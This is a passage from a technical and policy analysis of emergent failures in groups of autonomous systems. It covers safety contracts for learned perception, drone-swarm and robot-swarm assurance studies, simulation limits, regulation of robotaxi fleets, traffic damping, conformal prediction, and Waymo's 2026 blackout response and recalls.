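A contract that guarantees progress is harder to write. In the narrow street, each car might guarantee not to enter while the other could still be coming. This prevents a collision, but both cars can keep to it by waiting forever. Each car could also guarantee to go once the other has given way, but each guarantee then rests on the assumption that the other car gives way first, so the contracts still don't ensure that either car moves.

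### What a learned component can guarantee

If a learned model measures the distance to the leader, nobody can prove that its error never exceeds 2 metres. Engineers can only measure how often it does in tests, and the result applies only to the conditions they tested.

Let ε be the probability that the error exceeds 2 metres under tested conditions, and let *c* be the share of braking events that happen under those conditions. Outside them, the cautious assumption is that the guarantee may always fail. Then

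P(guarantee fails) ≤ *c*ε + (1 − *c*).

With ε = 0.001 and *c* = 0.98, the limit is about 2.1%, almost all of it from the 2% of events outside the tested conditions. A perfect model for the tested conditions would lower the limit only to 2%, so testing more conditions would help more than improving accuracy in those already tested.

For a line of cars, engineers can add up the limits on each follower's chance that its guarantee fails. With ten followers, the chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most 21%. This sum is valid however strongly the errors are correlated, which is useful when every car runs the same model. But with 50 followers the sum exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides a useful limit.

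### A guarantee for a formation of drones

*Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2022) derives a guarantee for a whole swarm of drones that accounts for errors in perception. The drones fly in a line behind a leader, each with a camera pointed at the ground. Each follower estimates its position relative to the drone ahead by matching features that appear in both drones' images. It then uses this estimate to move into the planned formation, so an error in the estimate can spread through the swarm.

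Hsieh and colleagues dealt with these errors by rounding. The controller rounds each distance to the nearest power of a number *a*, and it rounds angles to fixed steps. If the estimated distance rounds to the same value as the true one, the error has no effect on the drone's movement. For a true distance *r* that is itself one of the rounded values, the estimate *r̂* must satisfy

*r*/√*a* ≤ *r̂* < *r*√*a*.

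This is the contract for the vision software. With *a* = 1.21, for example, √*a* is 1.1, so at a distance of 10 metres the estimate must lie between 9.1 and 11 metres. The permitted error grows with distance, as the software's actual errors do.

If every estimate keeps to the contract, Hsieh and colleagues prove, the drones reach the planned formation and never come too close or drift too far apart. The proof covers only certain starting positions. The rounded starting distances must, for instance, have the same product as the planned distances. They also prove a limit on the expected number of updates, in each of which two drones adjust their positions:

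(Δ²/8) × *N*(*N*² − 1)(*N* − 1)/4.

*N* is the number of followers, and Δ depends on how many rounding steps the permitted distances and angles span. If Δ is 10, the limit is about 560 updates for four followers and about 11,000 for eight, although the drones may be much faster in practice.

To find out whether the vision software meets the contract, Hsieh and colleagues compared estimated and true positions at 10,000 places in a simulator, with two drones 2 to 20 metres apart. They chose *a* so that 99% of the estimates, or in a stricter version 90%, fell within the limits. But the proof requires every estimate to do so. Suppose a formation makes 100 updates, each based on two estimates, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 200 estimates keep to a contract that covers 99% of them is

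0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

A single bad estimate need not cause a collision, but the proof no longer applies once it occurs.

A larger *a* covers more of the estimates but makes the rounding coarser and leaves fewer starting positions from which the drones are provably safe. In fog, the software found fewer matching features, and the value of *a* needed to cover its errors rose steeply. In the heaviest fog, it was so large that no starting position was provably safe.

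Hsieh and colleagues also assumed that all drones take pictures at the same moment and exchange them without delay. Their vision software matches features and applies geometry, so the guarantee does not cover a learned network. The method could be used with a learned network, because it needs only a record of the size of the errors under each condition.

### Hazard analysis for interactions

Contracts help only with interactions that engineers have thought of. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for others. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which follows Leveson's view of accidents, analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what each controller controls and what feedback it receives, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each of these could come about. An action can be unsafe because a controller omits it, takes it in the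 wrong situation, mistimes it, or stops it too soon.

For two cars in a narrow street, the danger lies in the combination of their actions:

| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | They collide or block each other | Both get through in turn |
| Car A waits | Both get through in turn | Neither moves |

An analyst who studied only car A might well list waiting as its safe option. Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, supervised by Leveson, therefore extended STPA to look for unsafe combinations of actions. The extended method, STPA-Teaming, covers cases in which no controller takes responsibility for an action, several do, or they hand it over badly. Ten controllers with two options each have 1,024 combinations, so an algorithm groups similar ones. Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed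 aircraft and found causes of hazards that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. Such an analysis can show that a failure is possible, but it does not estimate how often it will happen.

Kaloudi and Li compared four risk analysis methods for a hypothetical swarm of drones in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*. In their scenario, an attacker feeds false data to the drones' sensors. The drones then misjudge their situation and issue wrong commands, and the error grows as they interact.

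Of the four methods, only STPA-SafeSec, a version of STPA that includes security, dealt well with interactions between components, feedback loops and changes over time. But it could not represent uncertainty and did not cover control software based on neural networks. Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects by probabilities, and a general framework for risk and vulnerability had roughly the opposite strengths. The fourth method, FMVEA, examines how each component could fail or be attacked, but it covered neither uncertainty nor interactions.

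An emergent failure that starts with an uncertain output involves both, so none of the four methods is sufficient alone, and Kaloudi and Li suggest combining them. They based their ratings on published descriptions and did not apply the methods to the swarm. Their comparison also excludes the more complex kinds of emergence, including those between systems of systems.

### The robot cloakroom

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a complete process for showing that a swarm of robots is safe. They adapted it from guidance for machine-learning components and illustrate it with robots that store and fetch coats at public events. The process has six stages:

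1. Identify hazards for the swarm as a whole, such as a blocked exit.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements.
3. Decide which data, test environments and measurements are needed.
4. Design the behaviour of the individual robots and test how the swarm performs.
5. Verify the safety requirements with mathematical models, simulation or physical tests.
6. Install the software on real robots, record where reality is likely to differ from the tests, and test again.

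Developers return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem. The results of all six stages go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

Many of the requirements apply to the swarm as a whole. For example, fewer than 10% of the robots must stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area, and fewer than five must ask a trained worker for help at the same time. An equivalent limit for robotaxis would have covered the surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout. Other requirements limit how much worse the swarm may perform when some of its robots are faulty. If half the robots lose half their wheel motors, the number standing still must rise by less than 10%.

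Abeywickrama and colleagues assumed a dry, smooth floor and people who carry devices that reveal their location to the robots. They did not consider robots that learn and did not work through all six stages for the cloakroom.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested part of the example in a follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*. Five robots searched for three coat carriers in a square arena 3.7 metres wide. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could be in the amber buffer zone around it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built mathematical models from the simulation data and used a program called a model checker to search them for violations.

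The robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators and in reality. In the model based on the simple simulator, a robot was in the red zone in 14 of 200 time steps, compared with 46 for the detailed simulator. The table compares the detailed simulator with the real robots.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
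| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |

The simulator was most accurate on the time a robot spent in the red zone and least accurate on crowding, which it underestimated by a factor of four. With only five physical trials, chance could explain part of the mismatch. The cameras tracking the real robots also lost sight of them 10–21% of the time.

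Entering the red zone is not an emergent failure as defined here, because the robots searched by moving in random directions and one could have wandered in alone. A closer example occurred in the simple simulator, where the robots spent more time avoiding obstacles and one another than doing their tasks, which the researchers warn could lead to a livelock. But no learned output was involved, because that simulator assumed perfect object detection and the real robots recognised objects by printed markers.

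### What simulation can rule out

If a simulation produces no failures, the failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

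When testing for emergent failures, each trial has to be an encounter between systems rather than a mile driven by one car. If two robotaxis meet in narrow streets 2,000 times a day in a city, a rate of 0.03% would still mean a deadlock about every two days. The trials must also be independent. If the 10,000 trials repeat 50 street layouts with tiny variations, they may provide little more information than 50 trials, for which the limit is 6%. The result also applies only to the software versions tested, and any of the companies might release an update the next day.

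Developers can find rare failures faster by making their causes more common in the simulation. Suppose two cars deadlock only if both hesitate for more than three seconds, and each does so in one meeting in 1,000. If they hesitate independently, the deadlock occurs once in a million meetings, and 10,000 ordinary trials would probably miss it. A tester can instead make each simulated car hesitate in one meeting in ten. About 100 of the 10,000 trials then end in deadlock. To recover the true rate, the tester counts each of them as

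(0.001 / 0.1)² = 1/10,000

of a deadlock, which again gives one in a million.

This calculation depends on how the tester models the cars. If both cars run the same software and hesitate in the same situations, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. More trials would not correct this thousandfold error, because every trial would include the false assumption that the cars hesitate independently. Similarly, a simulation in which the other car always gives way after three seconds can never produce a deadlock, however many trials a company runs. The simulated pedestrians described earlier, who ignore the robot, have the same kind of flaw.

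A company knows how its own cars behave but often not how its competitors' cars do. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, considers this problem in its guidance *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). A central regulator could collect details of every company's system and simulate them together, but the Club acknowledges that regulators might be unable or unwilling to do this. The alternative is for each company to treat other companies' vehicles as essentially unpredictable, which resembles the follower's worst-case assumption about braking.

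### What the standards and laws judge

Most of the main standards and laws take a single vehicle, product or company as their unit.

| Rule | Status | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | The driving functions of one vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | The safety case for one autonomous product |
| SCSC-153B | Guidance | One "platform", usually a single vehicle |
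| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | One high-risk AI system |
| California's robotaxi rules | Law | One company's vehicles, including some duties for its fleet |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Law | Vehicles and their operators, under principles that include overall road safety |

ISO 21448 covers harm from functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera system that misreads an unusual scene. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. Burton and McDermid link these risks to the emergent complexity of automated driving. A developer can include an encounter with another company's robotaxi among the scenarios, but under the standard it evaluates only how its own vehicle performs.

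UL 4600 sets goals and lets developers choose how to show they have met them, an approach that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call outcome-based. Their own safety-case templates add a useful technique, in which developers list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, and then try to answer them. An obvious defeater for the claim that a fleet is safe would be that every test involved only one car, but the technique doesn't ensure that developers will think of it.

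SCSC-153B covers interactions in more detail, with three objectives for everything a vehicle is meant to interact with. Developers should identify what could affect safety, ensure that interactions keep the vehicle safe, and ensure that it remains safe if another system is unavailable or unreliable. Because many copies of the same vehicle may share an area, the guidance recommends that developers justify how many they test together and from which starting positions, and it warns that the number of test cases could grow very quickly. But its objectives concern the safety of each vehicle, so two cars could meet them while blocking a street, if neither was in danger. Its publishers do not yet consider the objectives "proven through use".

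Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing the problem. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise within the system or its environment, in particular through interaction with people or other systems. It also requires developers to address feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after release, where biased outputs could influence later inputs. This second requirement does not cover a loop between two programs that no longer learn, such as the one between the two booksellers' programs.

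The article does not apply directly to most cars either. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval law and instructs the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. Those rules will therefore determine how far robotaxis have to meet a standard for interactions.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety is better with them than without them. The second aim could cover collisions between fleets, but not necessarily a blockage that lasts for hours and harms no one. Before officials permit a passenger service, they must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services it is likely to affect. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate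 incidents without assigning blame, and they could ask several companies for the records needed to replay a standoff. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

Two agencies regulate driverless cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits companies to test and deploy them, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. Since 1 July 2026, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, companies have had to maintain a telephone line for emergency officials and equip each driverless car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. If emergency officials tell a company to keep out of an area, the same law requires it to direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

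Another California rule penalises companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, October 2026). If regulators count each vehicle separately, ten cars that each delay a fire engine by ten minutes would not reach this limit. The rule gives companies a reason to clear blockages quickly, but it does not require them to show beforehand that their fleet can cope with an emergency.

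### San Francisco's request

San Francisco has asked for such a requirement. In its February 2026 filing, SFMTA urged the commission to work with the DMV to require robotaxi companies to prepare emergency plans suited to their fleet size. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plans, test the plans in joint exercises if asked, and update them when they add cars or expand their service area. They would also have to disclose how many of their cars had stopped, where and for how long.

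SFMTA argued that the requirements should grow with the fleet because the risk to the whole system grows with it, which fits the earlier calculations of simultaneous errors. Another warning, besides the blackout, came during a different emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting effective help. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted the company.

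The city also wrote that companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California as far as the Mexican border. The DMV had already approved the same areas, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). By SFMTA's reasoning, the commission's decision reduced the city's leverage. The city had already begun to look for support elsewhere by July, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

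The CPUC's proposed decision in the wider rulemaking addresses reporting and safety protocols for vehicles built specifically for driverless use. It remains unclear whether the commission will require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that ride-hail drivers and local officials have called on the commission to hand regulation to local leaders. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that transport officials in San Diego also called for more local control in November, after a ban on Waymo cars on California's freeways and an incident at a trolley station.

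Local control could fill one gap in the current rules. The state issues permits to one company at a time, while a city has to deal with all the fleets on its streets together. But a city would need data on where and why each company's cars stop to assess their combined effect, and Waymo has asked the commission to keep its detailed records of the blackout confidential.

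## What reduces the risk, and at what cost?

Each way a group of machines can fail needs its own remedy. Longer gaps between cars can stop a slowdown from growing along the line, but they don't help when hundreds of cars request assistance in the same minute. Some remedies also make another problem worse.

| Problem | Measures | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors grow from one system to the next | Damping | Road space |
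| Many systems err at once | Different models and sensors, spare staff, sorting of requests, growth in steps | False alarms, idle staff, slower expansion |
| Cautious systems block one another | Priority rules, random waits, messages | Delay, reliance on other operators |
| Doubt disappears between systems | Passing on several possible answers | More hesitation |

### Damping a line of cars

In the 2008 experiment on a circular track, 22 drivers produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring and controlling the speed of one. They told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody else would smooth out the stop-and-go waves.

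A driver in stop-and-go traffic usually speeds up when the car ahead pulls away, then has to brake. The controlled car was instead set to hold the average speed of the traffic, so the gap in front of it grew when the car ahead accelerated and shrank when that car braked. In one version, the car held its set speed as long as the gap was more than 6 metres and slowed down as the gap shrank further. If it was closing in on the car ahead at 3 m/s, it began to slow earlier, at a gap of 15 metres.

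The table compares the first period with waves in each experiment with the best period under control.

| Control of the one car | Speed variation | Fuel use | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, researchers chose the speed | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained human driver, researchers chose the speed | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Automatic, car estimated the speed itself | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

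The evidence that the controller made driving smoother is convincing, because the waves came back when control ended in the first two experiments. The gain in traffic flow is less certain. In the first experiment, flow rose from 1,827 to 2,085 cars an hour in the best period of control, but a second period at the same set speed gave only 1,938. Flow was highest, at 2,133, after the researchers switched the controller off.

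Damping also depends on a good estimate of the average speed. In the first experiment, 7.5 m/s worked best. At 8 m/s the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and a wave formed again, while at 6.5 m/s slightly fewer cars got through than before. An error in a learned model's estimate of the average could therefore weaken the damping. Stern and colleagues used hand-written controllers and tested them on waves caused by human drivers, not by machine-learning errors.

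In November 2022, the CIRCLES project tested the idea by putting 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, a road that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) calls the test the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway up to then. The cars used various control methods. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes one that ran on a single car and analyses its effect on speed variation over a 9.33-kilometre stretch.

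CIRCLES aimed to make highway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), its energy results rely heavily on models of each vehicle type's energy use, which researchers checked by running a Toyota RAV4 on a test stand. A highway test also lacks the simple comparison that was possible on the ring, because nobody can repeat the same rush hour without the controlled cars. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths reconstructed from cameras on the same highway. It estimates what smoother traffic could save, not what a given number of controlled cars would achieve.

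### What longer gaps cost

If every car in a lane drives at speed *v* with time gap τ, and each takes up ℓ metres including its distance at standstill, the number of cars that pass per second is

*v* / (ℓ + τ*v*).

In the earlier cruise-control example, at 30 m/s with ℓ = 7 metres, a lane with the unstable gap of 0.75 seconds could carry about 3,660 cars an hour if traffic stayed perfectly steady. At 1.24 seconds, where the line becomes string stable, it could carry 2,440, a third fewer. At 3.2 seconds it could carry only 1,050. The real loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because an unstable line develops jams, which also reduce the flow.

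Only some cars need to keep the long gap. In this model, one car with a 3.2-second gap damps waves enough to offset five cars with 0.75-second gaps. A lane with that mix could carry about 2,590 cars an hour, slightly more than if every car kept a 1.24-second gap.

But at 30 m/s a gap of 3.2 seconds is 96 metres long, and other drivers will move into it. If one enters in the middle, the car behind has a gap of about 1.5 seconds and must slow down to restore the original one, which creates a new disturbance. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may change lanes to enter large gaps on multi-lane roads. Their experiment used a single-lane ring, and they had told the drivers not to pass.

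*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes that connected cars respond to the traffic behind them as well as ahead, and suggests that drivers would then have less reason to overtake. It analyzes only a single lane and leaves lane changes to further research, so the objection about cut-ins remains unanswered. That objection matters most on busy roads, where damping would be most useful.

### Why a second opinion helps less than it should

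The obvious protection against simultaneous errors is to use systems that differ. Suppose a camera system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and one in five in fog, and that 1% of pedestrians appear in fog. Its average miss rate is about 0.3%. If a second camera system from another company had the same miss rates and failed independently, both would miss about 9 pedestrians in a million. But both have trouble in fog, so the rate at which both miss is

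0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0004,

or about 400 in a million. This is so even though the errors are independent within each kind of weather. Knight and Leveson suspected the same cause when separately written programs failed together, namely that some cases are hard for everyone.

The second camera system could instead be a radar that works well in fog but misses one in five pedestrians beside metal barriers. If 1% of pedestrians stand beside barriers, regardless of the weather, only about 9 pedestrians in a million go undetected by both systems. A second system helps to the extent that it fails in different situations from the first, which an operator cannot infer from who made the two systems.

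Adding a second sensor has drawbacks besides its price. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian, it responds to the false alarms of both, and the cars behind it face more unexpected braking. If it waits for both to agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses nearly everyone that either sensor misses.

An operator could also run different models in different cars. In the earlier example of an 800-car fleet, more than 250 cars err together in one minute out of 100. If half the fleet ran a second model whose errors peaked in different minutes, about 130 cars would err together in two minutes out of 100. A blackout would still affect both models, and the operator would have to develop and test two systems. The cars would also meet more vehicles that drive differently from them, which is one cause of mutual blocking.

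### Staff, queues and growth in steps

Spare staff help with a surge in requests, whatever its cause. Suppose a remote assistant needs half a minute per request. The five requests that arrive in an ordinary minute keep two or three people busy. Answering 256 requests within a minute takes 128 people, nearly all of whom would be idle the rest of the time. An operator can reduce the cost of idle staff by sharing them between cities, but only if the cities do not have emergencies at the same time.

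Sorting the requests by how many cars each one holds up is cheaper. Suppose one stopped car blocks nine others, a second blocks none, and each request takes a minute to answer. If staff answer the second car first, it waits one minute and the other ten cars wait two, for a total of 21 car-minutes. If they answer it last, the total is 12. Smith's suggestion that staff free particular cars first follows this logic. But the operator has to know which car is blocking which, and counting only its own vehicles can mislead it, because a lone robotaxi in front of a fire station may block no other robotaxi and still be the most urgent case.

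An operator can also reduce the number of requests. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Parked cars don't send requests about how to cross junctions, and staggering their return keeps them from all using the road at once. But people lose their rides when other transport may also be failing.

Growing the fleet in steps limits how far a surge in help requests can exceed any the operator has seen before. If an event causes 32 out of 100 cars to request help, it will probably cause about 64 out of 200 to do so, and the operator can hire for that before doubling the fleet. Waymo, for example, says that its request procedure worked in smaller outages and that it was revising the procedure to match its current scale.

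Expanding in steps works poorly against rare events. If a large blackout happens once every two years on average, a six-month step has a 78% chance of passing without one. The operator would then treat an uneventful six months as grounds to expand. Joint exercises like those San Francisco requested could test the response to such events without waiting for a real emergency.

### Breaking a standoff

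A fixed priority rule could settle who goes first in a narrow street. If the car going uphill always has priority, neither car has to predict what the other will do, but both have to agree on which one is going uphill. The original problem can return when a rule depends on an uncertain output. For example, if the street is almost flat and each car judges the slope correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other, both cars wait in 9% of meetings and both go in another 9%.

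Random waiting avoids the need to agree. Each car picks a waiting time between 0 and *T* seconds, and the one with the shorter wait goes first. The attempt fails if both set off within δ seconds of each other, before either can react. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − δ/*T*)².

Computer networks have long used similar random waits to keep two machines from repeatedly transmitting at the same moment. The best choice of *T* depends on how much time a failed attempt wastes. The averages below are for δ = 1 second and a loss of 10 seconds whenever both cars have to stop and back up.

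| Longest wait, *T* | Chance that an attempt fails | Average time until one car gets going |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 75% | 33 s |
| 4 s | 44% | 10 s |
| 10 s | 19% | 6.5 s |
| 20 s | 10% | 8.5 s |

One company can adopt random waiting without the others. If the oncoming car always sets off after the same fixed delay, a car that picks its wait at random from 0 to 10 seconds clashes with it in at most 20% of attempts. If the oncoming car never moves first, the randomly waiting car goes when its wait ends. But it has to start while it is still unsure, so it must move slowly enough to stop again. Random waiting can't help if a parked van leaves neither car room to pass.

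### Messages between vehicles

Messages could settle the matter faster, because cars would not have to guess each other's intentions, but designers have to plan for lost messages. If car A announces "I am going" and sets off, car B may miss the announcement and set off too. A safer design lets a car go only after it has received permission from the other. If A gives B permission and the message gets lost, both cars stay where they are and A can send it again. If one message in ten gets lost, independently of the rest, three attempts in a row will all fail only once in 1,000 times.

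Message losses are often correlated. During the jam of 4 July 2026, for example, many people nearby lost mobile service. Direct radio between cars does not need the mobile network, but it can also become congested when many vehicles transmit in one place. Messages are therefore most likely to fail in a crowd, where cars need them most.

When cars rely on messages to drive close together, losing those messages can cause a large slowdown. In the simulations described earlier, cars that exchanged data could keep gaps slightly above 0.4 seconds without amplifying disturbances. If they lose contact at 30 m/s and then need gaps of 1.24 seconds, each car has to drop back another 25 metres from the car ahead, which puts the tenth follower 250 metres further behind the first car.

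Messages also help only if other operators use them. If half the cars in a city can exchange messages and cars meet at random, only a quarter of meetings are between two cars that can. If 30% of cars can, the share is 9%. Every car therefore still needs a way to pass one that can't exchange messages, and most meetings might depend on it for years. A company also has to trust the messages it receives, since a competitor could program its cars to claim priority every time. Common standards and penalties could prevent this, but they need an authority over all the fleets, which a virtual system of systems lacks.

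### Passing on doubt as a set of possibilities

When one module or vehicle passes only its best guess to another, the receiver gets no information about the alternatives. The sender could instead pass a probability for every possible outcome, which is more informative but only as reliable as the model's calibration. It could also send a prediction set, a list or range of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability. The filter that tags unverified claims in teams of language-model agents is a simpler measure with a similar purpose.

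Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets around the output of any model. Suppose a forecaster predicts where an oncoming car will be in two seconds. The engineers take *n* recorded cases that they did not use for training and measure how far each forecast was from the truth. To allow a miss rate of α, they sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

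With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is 1.5 metres, the prediction set for a new case is everything within 1.5 metres of the forecast. The method guarantees that

P(true position lies in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new case is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee does not require a good model or correct confidence scores, though a poor model produces larger sets.

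The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the prediction sets may be right much less often by night than by day, as in the earlier calibration example. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night if they have enough data for each. Calibration cannot add an outcome that the model has no way to represent, however. Uber's software in Tempe did not consider pedestrians away from crosswalks, so a prediction set built on its labels would not have included a pedestrian there.

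Prediction sets must be larger to give the same guarantee for a whole group of vehicles. If ten cars each rely on a set with 90% coverage and their errors are independent, all ten sets contain the true outcome only 35% of the time. To guarantee 90% for all ten together, however strongly the errors are correlated, each set needs 99% coverage. But larger sets leave less free space, and a planner that avoids everything in them may find no path and stop.

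### When the forecast changes what happens

The guarantee weakens when systems react to one another, because the recorded cases were collected when the cars behaved differently. Suppose a company's records show that 90% of oncoming drivers in the narrow street move within 4 seconds, so its cars wait 4 seconds for the other driver to go. This works with human drivers. But when two of these cars meet, both wait and neither moves within 4 seconds, so the set is wrong every time.

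If such meetings make up 5% of the total, overall coverage falls from 90% to 85.5%. If they make up half, it falls to 45%. The model is the same as before, and the forecasts have failed because cars acted on them. More generally, if *d* is the largest change in the probability of any event between the recorded conditions and the new ones, then

P(true outcome lies in the set) ≥ 1 − α − *d*.

This limit is useful only if someone can estimate *d* before deployment, which is hard when *d* depends on how other companies' cars will respond.

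An adaptive version corrects the sets during operation. After each forecast it updates the permitted miss rate by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − *m*ₜ),

where *m*ₜ is 1 if the truth fell outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ determines the size of the correction. A miss lowers αₜ, so the next set is wider. This keeps the long-run miss rate close to α however the other cars behave. With γ = 0.01, it is within about one percentage point of the target after 10,000 forecasts.

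That is a strong result, but it concerns the average over time. The method responds only after a miss, and the misses may all come in one evening. It can also meet its target by including every possible outcome in the set, which gives a planner no useful information. If two cars both become more hesitant after misses, each could become harder for the other to predict, which would widen both cars' sets further.

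### What Waymo changed after the blackout

Unlike prediction sets, which preserve uncertainty, the change Waymo made after the San Francisco blackout removes some of its causes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company could now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage. Cars that encounter dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also described updates for handling surges in internal alerts. City officials said at the hearing that people had to move more than 60 Waymo cars by hand during the blackout.

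A short calculation shows why such a notice could help. Suppose a car's model reports that a signal is dark, and that it is 20 times as likely to report this when the signal is dark as when it is lit but hard to see. On a normal day, perhaps one signal in 1,000 is dark. The chance that this one is dark is then 2%, so the car should ask staff. If the car has been notified that half the signals in the area are out, the same report raises the chance to 95%. One notice to the fleet can therefore save staff from answering the same question hundreds of times.

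A car that doesn't request help also relies more on its own software. Besides detecting that the light is out, it must work out who reached the junction first, whether a pedestrian is about to cross and whether an officer is directing traffic. A remote assistant might have noticed a mistake about any of these. For illustration, suppose the cars would have requested help at 700 dark signals, and that in such cases they are wrong 2% of the time alone and 0.2% of the time with help. Without help, they would make about 14 errors instead of one or two. That may be worth it if waiting for help would block traffic across the city, but not if the staff can answer promptly, so the best policy would depend on the length of the queue of requests.

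A shared instruction can also be wrong for every car at once. If the power has come back but the notice has not expired, a car that fails to see a lit signal will still estimate a 95% chance that the signal is dark. The car may then treat a red light as a four-way stop. If 800 cars follow one instruction that has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that all 800 will be wrong together.

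An operator can limit this risk by giving each notice an expiry time and a precise area, and by letting a car's own observations override it. It could also try the notice on a few cars first, though this would delay the response of the rest. Waymo's blog post describes the notice as "context" that lets its cars navigate "more decisively", which suggests that it informs the car's own decisions without replacing them. Neither the post nor Jain's remarks to the hearing include an estimate of how many requests the change would prevent. Dark signals did not cause the jam of 4 July, so that jam did not test the change.

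### The recalls of November 2026

Two Waymo recalls illustrate how shared software can go wrong across a fleet. The company filed both on 19 November 2026 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appeared to cover all 4,488 cars in the fleet.

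The problems with closed lanes had begun months earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted for an earlier recall, describes the events up to June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) uses the November filing to describe the rest, and Rivers gives the date of the last incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
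| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software in all cars capable of driverless operation |
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymos enter closed lanes in at least eight more incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three Waymos enter lanes that cones mark as closed |

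The report on the earlier recall attributes the May incidents to cars that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A failure to recognise the zone would be the kind of wrong output that can affect many cars on the same day. The incidents do not appear to have been emergent failures, because nothing in the report suggests that one car entering the zone caused another to enter.

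The June remedy sensibly made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, without having to be certain. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered one. It was able to install all this within two weeks through fleet-wide software, but incidents with closed lanes continued in the autumn. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the November recall. In the meantime, it had taken its cars off freeways nationwide, after California banned them from freeways in the state. This removes the hazard but makes trips longer.

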